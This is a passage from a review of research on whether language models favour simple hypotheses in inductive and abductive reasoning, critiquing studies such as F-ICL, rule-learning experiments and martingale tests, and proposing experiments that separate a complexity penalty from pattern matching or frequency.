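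With several hidden facts, accuracy fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2 for all models except GPT-4o. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. If a model had the same independent chance of finding each fact at both heights, strong accuracy would have fallen from 80% to about 77%. The larger tree must therefore have made individual facts harder to find. At height 4, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of questions, but strong accuracy and quality were very low.

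GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B on all three measures. At low tree heights, their weak accuracy was often close to 100%, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees got taller. The gap between weak and strong accuracy is the most relevant result for simplicity, because it consists of answers that explained everything but weren't the simplest. Low strong accuracy alone can also reflect other mistakes, such as writing "rompuses are dalpists" when the hidden fact is "dalpists are rompuses", which reverses a relation without making the answer longer.

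The most common error at every height was to write unnecessary hypotheses. In one example, David and Brian are sorples, sorples are dropants, dropants are gompers, and Angela is a gomper. All three individuals are rainy. The model's answer included the simplest explanation, "every gomper is rainy", but also "every dropant is rainy", which follows from it. Less often, models restated observations, such as "Shirley is a borpin". Sun and Saparov identified these errors by reading 200 answers, then used GPT-4o to classify the rest. GPT-4o had to choose one error type for each answer, so the counts are approximate when an answer contains several.

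Worked examples in the prompt helped only if they resembled the question. Eight demonstrations with trees of the same height as the question's raised strong accuracy and quality at heights 3 and 4. Each of the eight showed the simplest hypotheses and the proof of every observation. Demonstrations with a single hidden fact in a height-1 tree brought no significant improvement. Those easier demonstrations show that one general rule is better than three restated observations, but not how to choose the right level in a tree of categories.

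Sun and Saparov also tried a prompt with a reasoning template, in which the model sets out the known categories, reads the observations, proposes hypotheses and uses them to prove the observations. This generally improved scores compared with simply asking the model to think step by step, especially for weak accuracy. That makes sense, because the template has the model check that its hypotheses explain everything, but not whether any are unnecessary. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B on questions from the benchmark raised strong accuracy by 11% at height 1 but by only 1.5% at height 4.

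### GPT-4's rules for coloured shapes

In the rule-learning experiments described earlier, Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write out its rule before labelling each new set of objects. They converted the rules to code to check what each one implied. For comparison, they took the most probable rule at each stage from a Bayesian model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, which builds rules from logical operators and favours short ones.

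For rules about an object's own features, GPT-4 labelled 93.4% of the last quarter of objects correctly, about the same as people. Many of its rules were longer than the Bayesian ones:

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Most probable Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|
| not circle | triangle or rectangle | not circle |
| circle or blue | blue or (yellow or green circle) | circle or blue |
| small and blue | small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle) | small and blue |

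Each row contains three ways of picking out the same objects, because the only shapes were circles, triangles and rectangles and the only colours were blue, green and yellow. GPT-4's third rule lists every possible shape, so the list excludes nothing. The first row is less clear, because "triangle or rectangle" has more words than "not circle" but each contains one operator.

On average, GPT-4's rules reproduced 90.1% of earlier labels and the Bayesian rules 95.7%. Loo and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4's rules are wordier "without any loss in likelihood", meaning the share of earlier labels that a rule reproduces, therefore holds for these three rules but not on average. By the end, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, and the Bayesian model in 82.4%. On the harder rules, which could involve comparisons between objects, GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule,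 while the Bayesian model found one in 22.7% of cases. GPT-4 instead tended to string together features of objects that had been labelled yes.

They suggest that, because people and GPT-4 had similar accuracy, people might also lack a strong bias towards short rules and might extend their rules to accommodate new examples. There are no human rules to test this against. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants for descriptions, but found them much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to be applying.

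A strong preference for short rules can also produce poor explanations. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", the Bayesian model's best rule was "larger than itself". No object is larger than itself, so this rule answers "no" every time, but it still matched 97% of the labels because so few objects were labelled "yes". GPT-4's rule, "small blue circle", was closer in meaning to the true rule and matched 98%.

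GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time on the simpler kind of rule. Loo and colleagues infer that the rule and the labels probably come from a common representation. But GPT-4 had already written the rule when it labelled the new objects, so it may have just followed what it wrote. Asking for the rule also seems to have changed the labels, since GPT-4's accuracy had been 98.7% when it wasn't asked for one. Its written rules therefore seem to have left out some of what it could use when predicting, although the change of prompt might also explain the difference.

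### When answers and explanations come apart

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers and explanations that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave on 480 grid puzzles. The researchers asked for an output grid and a rule for each puzzle, and judged the two separately. They classified each rule by whether it fit the examples using the concept that the puzzle's designers intended, fit them in some other way, or did not fit them.

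In one puzzle, the output should contain only the middle colour of a row. A person wrote essentially that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a longer one, which was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This longer rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, so a tester who looked only at the answer would have credited the model with the simple rule.

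The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Sorting by colour is easy to describe in that format but has little meaning in a picture. An apparent preference for a complex rule may therefore be a preference for a rule that is short when written in numbers.

When the models received pictures instead, accuracy fell sharply, from 77.1% to 5.6% for o3 at medium effort without Python tools. A substantial share of the written rules still captured the intended concept, even when the models could not produce the correct grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' grasp of the concepts on text puzzles and underestimates it on image puzzles. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the output grid followed from the written rule, so most of the mismatches were between the model's rule and the intended one.

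*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) scored actions and explanations separately in a text game. Players had to infer rules from earlier episodes, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and then carry out the necessary steps. On average, people led the strongest model by 13% in efficient success but by 30% in stating the rule.

Some explanations contain no general rule whose complexity could be measured. *Implicit In-Context Learning* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and o3-mini judged sentences in an artificial language. When asked to explain their judgements, the models wrote in many runs that they couldn't derive general rules and had rejected any sentence that differed from the examples they had memorised. Counting the words in such an explanation would not show how the model weighs simple and complex rules.

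### Weighting hypotheses by their length

If models write too many complex hypotheses, one remedy is to have them propose several and then give the shorter ones more weight. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this with GPT-4 on puzzles with grids of five by five cells. They multiplied each hypothesis's accuracy on the examples by a simplicity score

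1 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L is the hypothesis's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths among the proposals. The weighted hypotheses then voted on the colour of each cell.

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, this simplicity score depends on which other hypotheses are proposed. Suppose three hypotheses have 20, 30 and 40 tokens. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If GPT-4 proposes an irrelevant fourth hypothesis with 120 tokens, the first three scores become 1, 0.9 and 0.8, which cuts the penalties on the second and third by 80%. Under a prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits and each token counts as one bit, the first hypothesis would be 1,024 times as probable as the second, whatever else was proposed.

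Token length is also a poor proxy for complexity. Barber and colleagues report two hypotheses for a puzzle in which a shape moves to the centre:

- "Objects moved from original location to grid center, maintaining pattern."
- "Objects move toward center, shape and color preserved."

These describe almost the same change and had similar accuracies, 0.88 and 0.90, but the first received a weight of 0.265 and the second 0.181. That implies a simplicity score about 50% higher for the first. Barber and colleagues call the second longer, although as printed it has eight words and the first has ten. The measured length also included descriptions of what happens to individual objects, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the weight depended on how GPT-4 phrased its answer.

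GPT-4's rules for coloured shapes show the same problem more clearly. "Circle or blue" and "blue or (yellow or green circle)" give every object the same label, but the second would get a larger penalty if complexity were measured in tokens. A better method would convert the hypotheses to code, group those that make the same predictions, and measure each group's complexity by its shortest formula. This would remove the effect of GPT-4's wording, though the result would still depend on which operators the formulas can use.

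Some hypotheses are short because they leave out necessary information. For one puzzle, GPT-4 proposed that "vertical replications depend on object position" without stating how. Nobody could reconstruct a grid from that sentence alone, so its length is misleading.

The results don't show whether the weighting helps. On three puzzles, Barber and colleagues compared it with Bayesian averaging under equal priors. The weighted method got 64%, 100% and 60% of cells right, and Bayesian averaging got 48%, 100% and 64%. Each grid has 25 cells, so the totals were 56 and 53 cells. The two methods also measured fit to the examples differently, so even a larger difference might not come from the simplicity score. The weighted method imposes a preference for short hypotheses after GPT-4 has written them, so it can't show whether GPT-4 already preferred short ones.

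### Wordiness, failed search or a weak prior?

A model that writes an unnecessarily long explanation may still have a strong preference for simple hypotheses. It may have found the short explanation but written more because training for helpful answers taught it to be thorough. It may also have failed to find the short explanation. A third possibility is that its preference for simple hypotheses is weak, so it considers both the short and long explanations and gives them similar weight.

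The published errors offer some support for the first two. The answer about rainy gompers contained the simplest hypothesis, so the model had found it and then added another. In their published example prompts, Sun and Saparov ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations but don't ask for as few as possible, so a helpful model might reasonably include extras. Thoroughness is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4's rules about shapes, because Loo and colleagues told it to be concise. When the true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4 wrote a complicated rule about large green and medium yellow circles that reproduced only 71% of the labels. A failed search would explain the poor fit, but a tendency to write long answers wouldn't. The steep decline in taller trees also suggests that the search failed.

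An experiment could separate the three by combining predictions with explanations. Take the prompt with blue and green circles but no yellow ones. The tester would use separate conversations to ask for the label of a yellow circle without requesting a rule, to ask for the shortest rule that fits, and to ask for the label after listing both rules as candidates. The three causes predict different results:

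| Cause of the long explanation | Label, no rule requested | Shortest rule requested | Label, both rules listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | yes | "circle" | yes |
| Failed search | no | "blue or green circle" | yes |
| Weak simplicity prior | uncertain | "circle" | uncertain |

A real test would need many pairs of rules, including some in which the shorter rule is hard to find, since nearly all models would think of "circle". The tester should record the probabilities of both labels and vary the order in which the prompt lists the two rules. Running the same prompts on a model before and after it is trained to give helpful answers would show how much of the extra length comes from that training.

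## Telling a complexity penalty from pattern matching

A model can give a simple rule's answer without weighing any rules. Suppose a prompt lists three bit strings with their outputs, 0000 → 1111, 0110 → 1001 and 1011 → 0100, and asks for the output of 0001. The rule "flip every bit" gives 1110. The longer rule "flip every bit unless the string ends in 01" fits the same examples but leaves 0001 unchanged. Copying the output of the most similar input gives 1111, because 0001 differs from 0000 by only one bit. A model that ignores the inputs and goes by output frequencies gives each of the three listed outputs a probability of one third.

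Copying and counting frequencies are foils, deliberately superficial predictors that a tester uses for contrast. In this prompt, the answer 1110 would rule out both foils and favour the shorter rule over the longer one. Many prompts are less informative. In the experiment where GPT-4 had to copy a bit or take a majority, for instance, a vote among similar examples could often have given the same answer as the simple rule.

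A complexity penalty and pattern matching also predict different behaviour across several prompts. A model that copies should do badly when the correct output is not in the prompt, which makes no difference to a model that weighs rules. If the examples contain no errors, a model that weighs rules should keep its answer once every rule that still fits agrees on it. A model that copies can lose a correct answer whenever a new example resembles the query more closely than the earlier ones do. If a model merely recalls rules that are common in text, it should prefer the more common rule, even when that rule is longer.

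"Pattern matching" on its own predicts very little, because someone who has seen an answer can nearly always find a surface feature that fits it. A tester therefore has to specify the rival surface-feature explanations in advance, as with the complexity measure.

### A reference built from 86 million programs

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, the researchers Luan Ozelim and Hector Zenil compared language models with an exact Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are short computer programs. They call the benchmark F-ICL, after the small machine F that runs the programs.

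F has a tape of bits and a head that reads one bit at a time. Its five instructions move the head left, move it right, flip the current bit, and open and close a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1. The input is on the tape at the start, and the output is the stretch of tape the head has visited by the time the program stops. If the head starts on the first bit, the four-instruction program `[+>]` turns a leading run of 1s into 0s, however long the run is.

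Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to thirteen instructions, with limits of 1,024 steps and 128 tape cells. Each program has a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its code length, and for some tasks slow programs lose further weight. After some examples, the probability of an output s for a new input is

(total weight of the programs that fit the examples and output s) / (total weight of all programs that fit the examples)

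This is Bayes' theorem for programs that either fit the data or don't. Because F's blank tape consists of zeros, short programs tend to output zeros. To remove this bias, Ozelim and Zenil made the prior symmetric between 0 and 1 and paired every task with a copy in which all the bits are flipped.

They checked the benchmark by comparing the exact predictor with simple alternatives on 300 tasks drawn from a smaller version of the prior. The exact predictor's average loss fell from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits after eight. Predicting from output frequencies gave a loss 17.2 bits higher than the exact predictor's after one example and still 2.2 bits higher after twelve. The loss was about 13 bits higher for copying from the nearest input and about 7.6 bits higher for guessing uniformly.

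The foils are clearly worse than the exact predictor, but part of the gap comes from their overconfidence. Copying did worse than uniform guessing because it put nearly all its probability on one answer, which was often wrong. Averaging it equally with a uniform guess over the 199 possible outputs would cap its loss at about 8.6 bits. Tests should therefore include a less confident version of each foil.

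### What 105 model configurations did

Ozelim and Zenil then tested 105 configurations of language models, some of which were compressed versions of the same model. The models ranged from open ones with 0.8 billion parameters to systems such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. In induction tasks, a model received up to eight input–output pairs from a hidden program and predicted the output for another input. In continuation tasks, it received a program's output one symbol at a time and predicted whether 0, 1 or the end of the output would come next.

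They measured how far each model's probabilities were from the exact ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that never exceeds one bit. They then rescaled the divergence into a score of 1 for the exact predictor and 0 for the worst possible one. A "keystroke" predictor, which assigns probability 1/3 to each of 0, 1 and the end of the sequence at every step, scores 0.5.

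Some models answered up to 92% of induction queries correctly after eight examples, but their probabilities were far from the reference. Of the 46 models with usable probabilities, 45 scored below the keystroke predictor and one, gpt-oss-20b, scored about the same.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact reference | 1.00 |
| Average of the reference's predictions, ignoring the input | 0.73 |
| Table of output frequencies | 0.60 |
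| gpt-oss-20b | 0.51 |
| Keystroke predictor | 0.50 |
| Statistics of symbol pairs seen so far | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0.43 |
| Counts of single symbols seen so far | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 |

The table of output frequencies and the averaged predictions have an unfair advantage, because Ozelim and Zenil built both from the reference's answers. The predictors that use only the symbols seen so far scored about as well as the language models. This is consistent with the language models relying on simple statistics but doesn't establish it, because two predictors can be equally far from the reference and still make quite different predictions.

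The models' wrong answers are more direct evidence of pattern matching. In the 42 configurations with complete records, 41% of wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the prompt, rising to 70% after eight examples. Models did best when the correct output was the most common one among the examples (68% correct, against 59% otherwise). They did worst on the six tasks whose correct output did not appear among the examples (42% correct).

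Those six tasks also show a weakness in the accuracy figures. If the correct answer appeared among the example outputs in all the other tasks, a model could have solved those tasks by copying the right output. A benchmark of tasks like 0001 → 1110, where the correct answer never appears among the examples, would separate copying from inference much better.

Ozelim and Zenil also report that only 2.8% of errors matched the reference's most probable answer, and conclude that the models did not oversimplify. But the figure is low partly because, from the fifth example on, that answer was always correct, so no error could match it.

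### Answers that models lose again

The models also "un-solved" tasks, meaning they answered a query correctly and then got it wrong after seeing more examples. Across 98 complete runs, they made 6,545 of these changes and 13,702 changes from wrong to right, or about one loss for every two gains. The exact predictor had one loss for every nine gains, had none after the second example, and always recovered by the end. The models ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point.

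This evidence depends less on the choice of prior than the distance scores do. Examples without errors can only eliminate rules. Once all the rules with any weight agree on the query, no further example can change the answer, whatever weights the rules started with.

A Bayesian learner can still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one before that point. Suppose a complex rule is true, but a short wrong rule and a medium-length wrong rule also fit the examples so far. The short rule might happen to give the right answer to the query. If the next example rules it out, the learner switches to the medium-length rule, which gives a wrong answer. A learner that considers more programs than F's list contains may also reach agreement later than the reference does.

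Randomness explains some reversals too. When Ozelim and Zenil sent Claude Fable 5 the same prompts twice, it repeated its answer only 86% of the time. A tester should therefore run each query several times and count only reversals that exceed this variation. The number of reversals also depended on training. The base version of Ministral-3-14B un-solved tasks 9 times, the instruction-tuned version 39 times and the version trained to reason 54 times. Any instability may therefore come partly from later training rather than from in-context learning itself.

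The flipped twins provide another test that doesn't require an exact posterior. A solver that has found the rule should also solve the twin, giving the same answer with every bit flipped. The median model gave the flipped answer only 52% of the time. A learner whose prior favours zeros could fail this test when it has few examples, but that preference should matter less as examples accumulate.

### Corrections to the headline result

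Ozelim and Zenil's own checks limit what the 45 of 46 result can show. They selected tasks with equal numbers of short and long outputs, and of simple and complex ones, but the prior makes long, complex outputs rare, so the reference was not the best predictor for these tasks. On continuation, its average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, against 1.59 for the keystroke predictor, and 39 of the 80 configurations with usable scores predicted the actual symbols better than the reference. A low score means that a model's predictions differed from the reference's, and sometimes the model's were more accurate.

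Disagreement about when the output would end accounted for 89% of the continuation distance. Every selected output had at least three bits, but the reference often predicted an earlier ending. The models also made mistakes, and the median model gave a 44% probability to an immediate end, which was impossible.

When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still farther from the reference than the keystroke predictor. Their average distance was 0.121 bits, compared with 0.057 for the keystroke predictor. The main finding therefore still holds, but the effect is about a third of its original size. The ranking of models does not hold, because their order on this part of the task was almost unrelated to their overall order. The reported findings that larger models are no closer to the reference and that instruction tuning moves models away from it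 mainly reflect how models predict endings.

The keystroke predictor is also a stronger baseline than its name suggests. Each further symbol cuts an output's probability by a factor of three, so the predictor favours short outputs, as a Solomonoff-style prior would on a machine that can print but not loop. Scoring below it therefore does not mean doing worse than no inference at all. Models also score higher with more evidence. On induction, the average rose from 0.41 over all prompts to 0.49 over prompts with at least seven examples, where 25 of 81 configurations beat the keystroke predictor.

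Ozelim and Zenil told the models only that "one fixed hidden program" had produced the examples. They did not describe F, its prior, its limits or how they had selected the tasks. A language model could reasonably give more probability to other kinds of program, such as typical Python functions. Ozelim and Zenil accept that distance from their reference does not prove irrationality. They propose, but have not run, an experiment with three prompts: the original, one that fully describes the machine and prior, and one that also explains how the tasks were selected. They also had to switch off or minimise written reasoning in the newest models, because those models' probabilities are available only in that mode.

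The models' losses are compatible with many priors. A Bayesian learner that gives the true rule a prior probability w loses at most log₂(1/w) bits in total on that rule's output. Models had already lost more than 10 bits on 86.7% of the sequences, and more than 20 on 39.3%. But the keystroke predictor itself loses 14.3 bits over nine symbols, and a learner that spreads its prior over millions of rules gives many of them a probability below one in a million, which allows a loss of 20 bits. The losses rule out even fewer priors when the endings are excluded, because models then lost more than 20 bits on only 8.4% of sequences.

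An exact reference is most informative when the tester also controls the prior. Dalal and colleagues found that small transformers can then agree with the reference to within about 0.01 bits. For pretrained models, F-ICL rules out close agreement with one program prior but leaves open whether they penalise complexity as measured in some other language.

### Zenil's case against Solomonoff-like models

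In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more broadly that next-token training fits whatever conditional probabilities the data supply, and does not by itself weight explanations by program length. In their view, more computation can improve the fit but cannot change this principle, so developers must add an explicit search over programs, equations or other mechanisms to get something like Solomonoff induction. Both F-ICL authors also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for that benchmark.

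The evidence for this position comes from tests of 26 model checkpoints on sequences of three symbols. The reference is a mixture of 177,591 short programs, weighted by description length. A program that prints one symbol forever takes 3.58 bits to describe, while a rule that uses the previous two symbols takes 20.43 bits, so the first program starts with about 117,000 times as much weight.

The baseline for comparison is the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each symbol from its frequency so far and has no preference among programs. If a Bayesian mixture gives this code a weight of 0.10, its total loss on any sequence exceeds the code's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, every checkpoint exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best checkpoint's loss was 4.5 bits above the code's, the median was 36.5 bits above and the worst was 128 bits above.

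But this limit depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. A mixture that gave the code a weight of one in a thousand could trail it by 10 bits. When Zenil and colleagues extended the sequences to 256 symbols, the three checkpoints nearest the limit settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind the code, which fits a mixture that gives the code a smaller weight. Three others kept falling further behind, and no fixed positive weight could explain that if it continued indefinitely. Another test rejected the hypothesis that the models' predictions were a mixture of the listed programs. Any model that allows for a sequence outside the list would fail that test, even if it strongly favoured short programs.

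The paper's theoretical claim holds in a limited form, since next-token loss alone does not determine which hypotheses a model favours. But a model can still learn a preference for short programs from its training data, so the neutrality of the loss doesn't show that language models have no such preference.

Another of their experiments separates searching for rules from penalising long ones. Predictors were given the first 16 bits of 48 sequences and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer, trained only on those 16 bits, got 54.4% right. Weighting all compatible programs by length got 65.4%, but weighting compatible mechanisms equally got 74.8%. The main benefit came from having suitable hypotheses to choose from, and the length penalty made predictions worse. This doesn't show that length penalties hurt predictions in general, because the researchers picked equal numbers of ambiguous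 sequences from four families instead of sampling them from the length prior.

### Common rules and short rules

Neither foils nor exact references control for frequency. Simple rules tend to be common in text, so a model might favour them because they were frequent in its training data, not because they are simple. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) documents a strong effect of frequency. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

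In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Its gains over earlier models were largest on rare variants of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better on common tasks and answers than on rare ones. First-letter and second-letter acronyms need rules of almost equal length, so complexity can't easily explain a difference in performance between them. However, these studies measured how well models carry out a task, not which rule they prefer when two fit.

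Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain how a nearly ideal predictor can do badly on rare rules. Suppose a network's expected total loss on its training distribution is within η bits of the ideal learner's. If a rule has weight w in the training mixture, the bound on the network's total error on that rule is proportional to

log₂(1/w) + η/w

The first term also applies to the ideal learner when it has to find a rare rule. The second arises because the network is imperfect. With η at 0.01 bits, the two terms are 6.6 and 1 for a rule with a weight of one in a hundred, and 20 and 10,000 for a rule with a weight of one in a million.

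The second term can grow so large because rare sequences contribute little to the average loss. A network could guess at random after one unusual opening and predict perfectly everywhere else, and its average training loss would barely change. Li and Teng prove that an approximate predictor can fail this way, but they don't show that trained networks do. The extra error, averaged over the training mixture, is only of order η. If complex rules are rare in the mixture, as they are under Solomonoff's prior, this failure looks the same as a complexity penalty. Low accuracy on complex rules may therefore come from poor approximation of rare cases.

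To separate the two explanations, a tester can vary length and frequency independently:

| Rules that both fit the examples | Complexity penalty alone | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Equally long, one more common | No preference | The common rule |
| Equally common, one shorter | The shorter rule | No preference |
| One short and rare, one long and common | The short rule | The common rule |

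The last row gives the most decisive comparison. For example, a prompt could show "pear, apple, fig" becoming "apple, fig, pear" and "tulip, iris, rose" becoming "iris, rose, tulip". Both "move the first word to the end" and "put the words in alphabetical order" fit these examples. For the new list "ash, oak, elm", moving the first word gives "oak, elm, ash", while alphabetical order gives "ash, elm, oak". Alphabetical order is surely the more common instruction, but it requires comparing words letter by letter.

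Again, which rule is shorter depends on the programming language. Python has a built-in sorting function, so alphabetical order can take less code than moving a word. The tester would have to choose a language without such a function, or use several languages and keep only the pairs where the same rule is shorter in all of them. Other prompts should use lists that fit only one of the rules, to check that the model can infer each rule.

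A single pair would show only which influence is stronger in that case. With many pairs, the tester could fit

log odds for rule A over rule B = a × (length of B − length of A) + b × log(frequency of A / frequency of B)

A clearly positive value of *a* would show that the model prefers shorter rules more than their frequency explains. Frequencies are hard to estimate because one rule can appear in text in many forms. Counting the phrase "alphabetical order", for example, misses every alphabetized list that doesn't include the phrase. With small transformers, experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the frequencies in the training data themselves.

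Models may acquire a simplicity prior from how often they see patterns in training, so a preference that comes from frequency is not always evidence against such a prior. Tasks where the shorter hypothesis is not the more frequent one can distinguish a preference for simplicity from a preference for frequency.

### Can the predictions be Bayesian at all?

A model that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' theorem must also make predictions that agree with one another. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test this without needing to know the prior. Their test applies to exchangeable data, such as coin flips, whose order carries no information. For such data a Bayesian predictor must satisfy

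p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. The next flip and a flip ten steps later must have the same probability of heads, given the flips so far. It follows that if the model generates further flips itself and then predicts again, its average prediction shouldn't move. This is the martingale property, a name for quantities whose expected future value equals their present value.

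Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has seen three heads and one tail. It gives heads a probability of 4/6, which rises to 5/7 if the next flip is heads and falls to 4/7 if it is tails. The average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7, which is 4/6 again. Flips that the learner generates itself contain no new information, so they can't change its belief on average.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sequences of simulated coin flips to continue. When the models saw 50 flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. In the main test with numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a text version about whether patients had a symptom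 and a disease. These models are several generations old.

The paper's conclusion that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian holds for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. As Falck and colleagues recognise, failures on long sequences may result from a small chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step. If that chance is 1%, a model has a 22% chance of departing at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100.

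A perfectly Bayesian learner can also fail the test if it doesn't assume that order is irrelevant. After 01010, the ideal learner described earlier, which weighs Markov chains of orders 0 and 1, gives a 69% probability that the next symbol is 1 and a 37.5% probability that the symbol after that is 1, because it predicts that the alternation will continue. A language model trained on a lot of ordered text may likewise assign some probability to a pattern in coin flips.

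Passing the test wouldn't show that a model weighs hypotheses, because the foil that predicts each outcome with its raw frequency so far passes just by counting. After three heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 3/4. Its average prediction one flip later is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5, which is again 3/4. The test also can't show that a model prefers simple hypotheses, since a Bayesian learner that favoured complex ones would pass as well.

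### Matching that penalises complexity

Attention heads can approximate Bayesian smoothing by comparing contexts. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds earlier places in the context that resemble the current one and copies what came next. If it used only exact matches, it would amount to raw counting, which is unreliable when there are few matches.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that such a head can also use partial matches. For a Markov chain of order 2, it compares the last two symbols with the two symbols before every earlier position s. The position receives the weight

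wₛ = exp(β₁ × [most recent symbol matches] + β₂ × [older symbol matches])

where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The head then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the symbols at those positions. Very large values of β₁ and β₂ leave only exact matches with any influence, and smaller values let partial matches contribute.

Suppose that each matching symbol multiplies a position's weight by 5, so an exact match on two symbols has weight 25 and a match on only the most recent symbol has weight 5. The context contains one exact match, which is followed by x. It also contains four positions where only the most recent symbol matches, and these are followed by y three times and x once. If there are no other positions, x gets 30 of the total weight of 45, or 67%. Without the exact match, x would get 25%. With twenty exact matches, all followed by x, it would get 97%.

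The circuit therefore relies on shorter contexts while evidence about the longer one is scarce, and on the longer context once exact matches accumulate. An ideal learner moves from a simple class to a complex one in the same general way. A marker at the start of the sequence adds another kind of smoothing. The head gives the marker a fixed share of its attention, which in effect adds a constant to every symbol's count, as a Bayesian learner with a suitable prior does.

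D'Angelo and colleagues tested this with order-2 chains over five symbols. When each two-symbol context had its own independently drawn probabilities, adding a constant to the counts was the Bayes-optimal method. Transformers trained with the beginning marker came close to this optimum. Without the marker, transformers used partial matches and also approached it.

In another version, contexts that shared their most recent symbol tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. A constructed network with only two adjustable numbers, β₁ and β₂, predicted as well as fully trained transformers, and all of them beat methods that add a constant. The exact Bayesian prediction has no simple formula in this case, and the networks were compared with those simpler methods instead, so the result does not establish that the two numbers reproduce the exact prediction. The attention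 patterns of trained networks, including standard transformers, did show the predicted matching, with more weight on the most recent symbol.

This circuit gives less influence to the more flexible description when data are scarce, without listing hypotheses or calculating a marginal likelihood. In this case, the network implements a kind of complexity penalty by matching patterns, so "only matches patterns" and "penalises complexity" describe the same predictions at two levels.

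The two descriptions imply different weights when the orders differ in how well they have predicted the next symbol. Suppose two prompts each contain ten exact matches and thirty partial ones. In the first prompt, the same symbol always follows an exact match, while in the second, the symbols after exact matches vary as much as those after partial matches. With fixed β values, exact matches receive the same total weight in both prompts, because the weight depends only on how many symbols match. An ideal learner would give order 2 much more weight in the first prompt than in the second.

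Deora and colleagues trained transformers on chains of orders 1 and 3, and the transformers switched between bigram and tetragram statistics even though both kinds of context had the same length and would typically contain similar numbers of matches. This suggests that they did more than match with fixed weights. D'Angelo and colleagues always generated their sequences from order-2 chains, so the task never required choosing between orders. A tester could check whether a network compares orders by keeping the match counts fixed and varying only how predictable the symbols after the matches are. The tester could then see how closely the network follows the ideal learner by checking whether its preference for the simpler order grows with the logarithm of context length.

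Contrasting a complexity penalty with pattern matching is therefore useful only when comparing specific predictors. For example, copying the nearest output can be distinguished from applying the shortest rule wherever the two give different answers. But pattern matching in general may not be distinct from penalising complexity, because a sufficiently refined way of matching can favour simple hypotheses as strongly as a Bayesian prior does.

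| Test | What a clear result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare probabilities with an exact reference and with foils | The named foils, if the model is much closer to the reference; that particular prior, if it is far away | Other priors and complexity measures; subtler kinds of matching |
| Use queries whose correct output appears nowhere in the prompt | Copying an output from the prompt | Recall of a rule that is common in text |
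| Flip or rename the symbols consistently | Reliance on particular symbols, if the answers change to match | Matching on relations such as repeats; a prior that treats symbols differently |
| Add examples after the rules that fit agree on the answer | Bayesian weighing of those rules, if answers reverse more often than on repeated runs | Whether a stable model favours short rules |
| Set a short, rare rule against a long, common one | Frequency as the only cause, if the short rule wins | Whether other languages rank the rules the same way; how accurate the frequency estimates are |
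| Apply the martingale test | Exact Bayesian prediction that treats order as irrelevant, if the model fails | Bayesian learners that look for patterns in the order; whether a model that passes is only counting |
| Examine and alter attention heads | A proposed circuit, if disabling it changes nothing | Whether larger models use the same circuit; whether the circuit compares hypothesis classes |
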